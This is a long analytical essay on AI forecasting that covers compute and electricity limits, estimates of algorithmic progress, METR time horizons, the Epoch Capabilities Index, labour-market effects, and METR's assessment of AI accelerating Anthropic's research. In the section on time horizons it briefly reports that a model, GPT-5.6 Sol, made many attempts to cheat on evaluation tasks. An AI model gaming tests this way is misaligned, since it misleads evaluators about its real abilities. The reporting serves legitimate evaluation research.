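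Once the largest developers have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry makes more. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective a year. At that rate, to buy four times as much new compute each year as the year before, the industry would have to spend about three times as much (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Josh You says, more cautiously, that capital spending would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030 and $64 trillion in 2033, which is more than half of what the world now produces in a year.

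An economy growing at 3 percent a year could not pay for compute to keep quadrupling into the 2030s. Somebody has to buy what the chips produce, and buyers' incomes would have to rise very fast to cover it. After about 2030, compute could therefore keep growing at the rate that makes transformative AI look likely only if AI had already begun to raise economic growth dramatically.

Computing power would still grow a lot if spending on chips stopped rising. Suppose the world's stock of compute triples in 2027 and spending then stays flat, while chips keep improving by 30 percent a year. Because companies would add new chips to the old ones, the stock would grow by 87 percent in 2028, 60 percent in 2029 and 49 percent in 2030, ignoring chips that wear out. It would be about four and a half times as large after three years, compared with 27 times if it kept tripling every year. Developers could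 also keep training better models with the compute they had.

How much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly depends on where better algorithms come from. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute also improves algorithms, by paying for experiments. From this they derive that models' time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, each doubling of the time horizon would take twice as long. But their assumptions rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which many people who expect transformative AI soon base their forecasts on.

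Forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 or 2028 depend on only another year or two of current growth in compute. A forecast of 2034 cannot simply extend the trends of the past few years, because compute will probably be growing much more slowly by then.

### Electricity, chips, buildings and money

AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. American data centres of all kinds used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a government laboratory's projection that this share will be between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028. The projection dates from December 2024, before companies announced many of their largest sites.

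Supplying that much electricity is partly a political problem. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed lowering its expectations for 2027 after candidates who favour restrictions won seats in November. Opposition has stopped few of the big projects so far. AIAIAI.FYI lists 96 large sites in operation or under construction and eight projects that opponents or courts have contested, blocked or cancelled, though its list of contested projects is probably incomplete.

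Chip production has grown faster than expected. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with a factor of 1.65 coming from making more chips and 1.35 from making each chip better. The stock roughly tripled in 2025. But chip output can't grow faster than the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

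Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. Such a shortage favours the richest firms, because they can outbid everyone else for the available chips.

Constructing the buildings is a more immediate problem. By September many gigawatt-scale projects were running late, and OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to use in the meantime, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). Replacing one gigawatt would take 33 to 50 such sites. A large site takes years to build, but installing the chips is quick. CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to install them in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's campus in New Mexico,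 now under construction, will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, three times what the company had in total at the end of 2025. Companies are therefore deciding now how much compute they will have in 2028, and they could not add much at short notice if a breakthrough made them want more.

Capital spending by the hyperscalers has been growing by about 70 percent a year. It reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, within 1 percent of Epoch AI's February projection, and would exceed $1 trillion in 2027 if the trend continued. Spending that grows at this rate buys two to three times as much computing capacity each year, less than the fourfold growth the leading developers are used to.

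In August Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power. Anthropic's record stock market flotation in November supports that view. The picture is less clear for OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is about the same as its annualised revenue, and OpenAI also has to pay salaries and other costs, so its growth depends on investors.

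Buildings and permits therefore look like the tightest limits until about 2028, and money after that. Neither is likely to stop growth outright.

### How much of the progress comes from compute

All this matters less if models become more capable through better methods rather than more chips. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance. They base this on an equation that predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, from its training compute, release period and developer. In the equation, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

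The best model in the earliest part of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which took about 10²³·⁹ operations to train. The best in the latest part was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took about 10²⁷·⁶. GPT-4.5 therefore used about 5,000 times as much compute, which should have added 2.9 to the log-odds, but the actual gain was 2.5. Methods shared across the industry added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3, but GPT-4.5's inefficient use of compute subtracted 1.3.

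Starting the comparison at Llama 2 makes the role of compute look larger. GPT-4, a stronger model released a few months earlier, in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Training compute grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compared with 5,000-fold when Llama 2 is the starting point. The compute figures for the large closed models are outsiders' estimates, but scaling remained the main cause when the researchers left those models out.

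Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, takes almost the opposite view. On 4 December he published Anthropic's internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure. GPT-4.5, which is far weaker than this year's Claude models, took 40 times as many operations by the estimate that Mertens and colleagues use.

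Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the ones that matter. The limit includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded it. He guesses that the company's next big model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had earlier noted that Mythos cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. Anthropic may also be unusual, because its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that it trains models more efficiently than its rivals do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

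*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gives an estimate between the two. Ho and colleagues compared models' training compute with their scores on the scale that became the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute developers needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year.

### Why both sides could be right

Much of the disagreement is arithmetic, because the share of progress credited to algorithms depends as much on how fast spending grew as on how important compute is. If compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, algorithms account for 56 percent of that growth. Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods improved 7.5-fold over a period when the best model's compute grew 5,000-fold, which gives algorithms only 19 percent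 on the same scale. If training runs stay near 10²⁶ operations, algorithms will account for nearly all the growth.

The two sides also measured different kinds of model. Mertens and colleagues used data ending in March 2025 and left out reasoning models because they could not count the compute these models use while answering. Much recent progress came from reasoning models. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but it scores 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while o3 scores 149, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of that gain comes from using more compute, since reinforcement learning and long answers both use a lot of it.

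Estimates of algorithmic progress differ enormously depending on the models compared. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model design between 2019 and 2025, or 44-fold in all, in very small models. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the smallest amount of compute that had yet sufficed to reach a given level. In yearly terms, the estimates are:

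| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | Pretraining of very small models on public data |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5-fold | Methods shared across the industry, without reasoning models |
| Epoch AI | About 6-fold | Frontier models on many benchmarks |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with a level that another model has already reached |

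The highest figure depends heavily on a few models that used compute inefficiently. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that the developers of models such as Grok 3 had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. Although the figure is a fair measure of how quickly followers can catch up, it is a poor measure of how quickly the frontier advances.

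Some methods help little in a small training run but a great deal in a large one, which may instead explain the low figure for small models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10 percent of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that adopts the design and also moves to the larger run gains from both, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide the gain between them. Patel and Han likewise think the main achievement of work on model design was to make much larger training runs possible.

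Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is compatible with his other claims because little of it goes into a final training run. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. Anthropic probably had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could do 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days if they ran at 40 percent of that speed. The company uses most of the remaining time to serve customers, generate training data and run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

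The size of the largest training run, which laws and forecasts have often relied on, is becoming a poor guide to who is ahead. Total research compute is probably a better guide, but companies seldom publish it.

The change has mixed effects on whether a few firms will keep the technology to themselves. At the same 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost around $200 million at $3 an hour. Dozens of companies and many governments could afford that, but they lack Anthropic's methods. Finding those independently would take years of experiments on far more chips than most of them have. A follower that obtained the methods through a leak or a new employee would need far fewer chips.

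## What capability tests show, and whether they carry over to real work

Forecasters judge what AI models can do mainly by METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 or 2028 use both, so their reliability depends heavily on how researchers calculate these measures and whether high scores predict useful work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

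METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers collect tasks that come with full instructions and that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They pay skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed.

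Next, an AI agent attempts each task several times, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve gives the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For an agent with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6, the chance is about 70 percent for a one-hour task and 30 percent for a 16-hour task.

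The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. A colleague who already knows the code might need much less.

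### From minutes to a working week

On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a time horizon of under four minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's o3 reached two hours in April 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than five that November. Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours.

The speed of this growth depends on which models the researchers include. The first three rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the last row, which dates from November.

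| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Recent models, November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time, which since 2024 was 109 days on METR's older task set and 89 on the newer one. The range for any single model is also wide, running from about three to twelve hours for Opus 4.5.

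By spring 2026 METR's test set had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. The January set contained 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The Decoder notes that only five tasks in the set were 16 hours or longer. In May Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above that level were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its ability.

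Cheating made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more attempts to cheat by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR did not endorse any of the resulting estimates of the model's time horizon, which varied with how cheating was scored. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, according to R&D World.

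*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is an update that added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. On the new set, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If this time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours by mid-2027 and to a working year of about 2,000 hours by mid-2028. The trend in the original 2025 paper did not reach a working month until 2030.

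It's unclear what a one-year horizon would mean. In January, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that most months-long human projects require people to work together, whereas the tasks in the set were self-contained. The same author noted that the AI Futures Project's model includes a poorly known number for how much harder or easier each further doubling becomes. Changing that number can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

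### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a short time, because once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to compare. GPT-6 Astra scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this problem by combining dozens of easy and hard benchmarks on one scale.

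The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty. The expected score is then

score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores together. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different sets of benchmarks. If an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium one and a hard one, the medium benchmark connects their results.

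Epoch AI then fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places.

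The models' abilities are more uneven than a single score shows. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Todd suspects that mathematics largely determines the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's internal version gives more weight to coding and work by agents. The two versions can therefore give different rates of improvement for the same company.

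### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up since 2023. It used four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and scores on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

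A curve flexible enough to match past data closely can still predict badly, so the researchers fitted each curve to the early models only, used it to predict the following six months, and recorded the error. They then added the next model and repeated this. On every measure except WeirdML, two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did better than a single straight line. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster.

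WeirdML showed no acceleration. One possible reason is that it gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. Another is that there is too little data to detect an acceleration, because the results include only about a year of models from before reasoning models arrived.

A pair of straight lines represents progress that changed speed once, in 2024, and then stayed steady. In an intelligence explosion, the curve would keep steepening. Several steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the April test cannot rule out either pattern. The test also came before most of this year's strongest models.

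### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to paid work by testing AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had already paid professionals to do. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 percent.

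This result on freelance projects is probably the strongest evidence that gains on tests carry over to paid work, because people judge the whole product and give no credit for part of a project. An agent that fails on 59 percent of projects still can't replace a freelancer, but it could do a lot of the work if someone competent checks its output. However, freelance projects suit AI better than most jobs do, because the client has already written down what they want and there are no colleagues to deal with.

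Models did less well on ordinary office tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index.

Even so, people do seem to work faster with newer models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight working hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The study used only one task, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

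### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics provide a different kind of evidence, because no model could have been trained on their answers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than the total resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

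OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October. The next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, while human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025.

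Djbinder found no support for the idea that AI succeeds because it is good at searching for counterexamples, which takes patience more than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

### Training for the test

Developers can train models on almost any task that a computer can grade, so models may become good at tests without becoming equally good at real work. An author writing for METR accepted this point in January. A fair test would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, and such tests are hard to make.

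Results in mathematics make it very hard to argue that the models have just memorised tests. The rise in the Remote Labor Index also weakens that argument, though developers can train for freelance work too once they know people are measuring it. Cheating is a newer reason that scores can mislead. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how it treated attempts to get around the task.

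### Tasks without a clear answer

The sceptics' doubt about work that computers can't check is harder to answer. METR has found similar growth in time horizons in other fields, but from very different starting points. In January the time horizon for using a computer by looking at the screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models were poor at interpreting images. Models are improving at these tasks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6 percent of a set of them in roughly 40 minutes each, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7 percent in roughly 75 minutes each.

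Models' judgement has improved less. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR had seen Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised by the November results.

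Company data show how large the difference may be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

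The novelist and technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that the best-known charts are badly wrong (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026). He estimates that if benchmarks were a good guide, the best models on 1 September should have completed 27-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. He puts the task length at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI, which is 133 times shorter, and about nine minutes inside Google. But Naam derived the 27 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR never measured it. When he compares the same models inside and outside the companies, the gap falls to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

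At 50 percent success, the gap looks smaller again. METR's tests give a time horizon of about 40 hours, while OpenAI's researchers see nearly half of two- to four-hour tasks succeed, a difference of 10 to 20 times. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, real research work would be 12 to 16 months behind the tests. That delay would hardly matter for a question about 2036 if performance on real work improves as fast as performance on tests. Naam thinks it doesn't, because OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern continues, forecasts based on the time horizon will be too early by a growing margin.

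### Reliability when mistakes are costly

A METR author estimates that some tasks, where errors are costly or hard to notice, are worth automating only at success rates above 98 percent.

By Todd's figures, Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person 14 hours half the time, but only one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. Fitting METR's formula to both numbers gives a slope (β) of about 0.53. If the same curve held at 98 percent reliability, the longest task Opus 4.6 could do would take a person about 30 seconds.

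METR reports that its time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would go from completing half of tasks of a given length to completing 80 percent in about 14 months, and from half to 98 percent in a little over three years. At that rate, they would complete 98 percent of tasks that take a person a working week by around 2030.

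The last step extrapolates the curve far beyond the data. To measure success at 99 percent, METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. Today's tests therefore can't show whether the need for high reliability might delay the automation of high-stakes work by a few years or by much longer.

### What has reached the economy

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is roughly a tenth of 1 percent of world output. Their customers may gain much more than they pay, but so far that gain is hard to find in national statistics. World output is still growing at around 3 percent a year. American output per hour worked grew between 2 and 3 percent in 2025, according to official figures, which is faster than was typical in the 2010s. Total factor productivity usually grows more slowly than output per hour.

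The evidence on jobs is mixed and mostly predates the agents of 2026. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found essentially no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. Students seem to expect worse job prospects, as American undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026).

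Scientists' experience may help explain why large time savings produce small changes in output. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, published in September. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

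Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, so a scientist who used the time as productively as the rest of the week would get 21 percent more done. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that gain is nearly 5 percent a year. If every worker had made the same gain and turned all of it into output, the economy would have roughly reached the lowest proposed threshold for transformative AI, which is total factor productivity growth of 3 to 5 percent a year. The growing backlog suggests that even scientists are not turning all of their gain into finished research.

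The higher thresholds, world growth of 20 to 30 percent a year, are much further away. Time savings could not sustain that rate for long, since even halving the time every existing task takes would double output only once. Growth that fast would require AI to do whole jobs, including the testing and physical work that now slow scientists down.

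## How far AI is already speeding up AI research

AI has barely changed national statistics so far, but it may already have a large effect inside the companies that build it. Forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 depend heavily on METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied test scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

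METR did not try out any unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did have their test scores and the dates on which most employees could start using them. It could therefore put these models on the same timeline as released ones. Mowshowitz notes that including the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

That figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, they have gained 19 in the year since October 2025. METR's other estimates vary widely:

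| Basis of the estimate | How many times faster than before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing assumptions, such as how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. These assumptions determine how far apart the best models appear on the scale, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

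METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look too large. Or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparisons between companies misleading. The true figure is probably nearer 1.4 in the first case and nearer 1.9 in the second.

Most of the team settled on a doubling compared with March 2024 to October 2025, based partly on evidence they could not publish. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind on which AI has improved most.

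### Was AI the cause?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

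So far AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Researchers did see "signs of life" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

In a November comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, offers a different explanation. On the public index, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate stayed the same until late 2025, then also roughly doubled. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's jump, because agents were still too weak. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

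This fits METR's view of late 2025 but not its view of October 2026. For both to be right, AI must have become the main cause as the gains from the new training methods faded, leaving the overall pace about the same. That could happen, but index scores alone are not enough to establish it. The material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for crediting AI.

### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks among the missing material. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models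 more capable.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said he had reached many of the same conclusions and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

In August, Anthropic publicly understated its progress, despite the worry that it exaggerates to impress investors. It said that AI had sped up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's July models may already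 have crossed its early warning threshold.

### Research labour and experiments

Forecasters often use a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on two inputs, to describe how research labour and compute for experiments combine. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses this version:

R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here R is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments, each relative to its earlier level. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone raises it by 46 percent, and doubling compute alone by 37 percent. With no extra compute, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace.

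The exponents are rough estimates. The formula also assumes that more labour can always at least partly make up for scarce compute. If researchers could do nothing useful until an experiment finished, even a hundredfold increase in labour would achieve less than the formula predicts.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a similar function to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's staff. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

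Cotra's calculation starts with effective compute. Suppose it grows 24-fold a year, fourfold from training compute and sixfold from better algorithms. For progress to be twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 24 × 24, or 576-fold, a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, the other 144-fold has to come from better algorithms, which would have taken 2.8 years at the old rate. Cotra calculates that algorithmic progress is 2.5 to 3 times faster, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

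She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so both exponents are one half. The pace of algorithmic progress therefore rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. With Greenblatt's exponents, it takes about 3.5 to 7.4 times the labour.

Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic used to make up for this by hiring people and buying chips. Cotra assumes that neither hiring nor chip buying has sped up, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. She thinks the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold after several months, although it could be much more or less. A tenfold increase would be like giving every researcher ten working days for each day that passes.

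In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

### Tadepalli's objection

Cotra's calculation leaves out any unusual growth in compute for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiments use different chips, or the same chips at different times. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to give them proportionally more compute. On that assumption, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

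The same function explains his result. To make algorithmic progress 2.8 times as fast through labour alone, researchers would have to become 6.5 times as productive. If compute grows in proportion, 2.8 times the labour and 2.8 times the compute are enough. On a logarithmic scale, labour then contributes 55 percent of the gain and compute 45 percent. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If that 80 percent includes the effects of both labour and compute, AI itself accounts for 44 percent of the total acceleration and compute for 36 percent.

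But only compute growth above the old trend could explain an acceleration, because Anthropic was already adding chips quickly before October 2025. Under Greenblatt's function, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half only if experiment compute reached about twice the level the old trend predicted. If compute normally grew fourfold a year, for example, it would have had to grow about eightfold.

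Anthropic's computing power will grow roughly fivefold in 2026 if outside analysts' forecasts of its electrical capacity are right. For its experiment compute to grow eightfold, Anthropic would have had to move a lot of compute to experiments from customers or final training runs. It may have moved some, since most of this year's Claude models took fairly modest training runs. But if experiment compute ended up only 50 percent above trend, it would explain about 18 percent of the acceleration, and AI would explain most of the rest.

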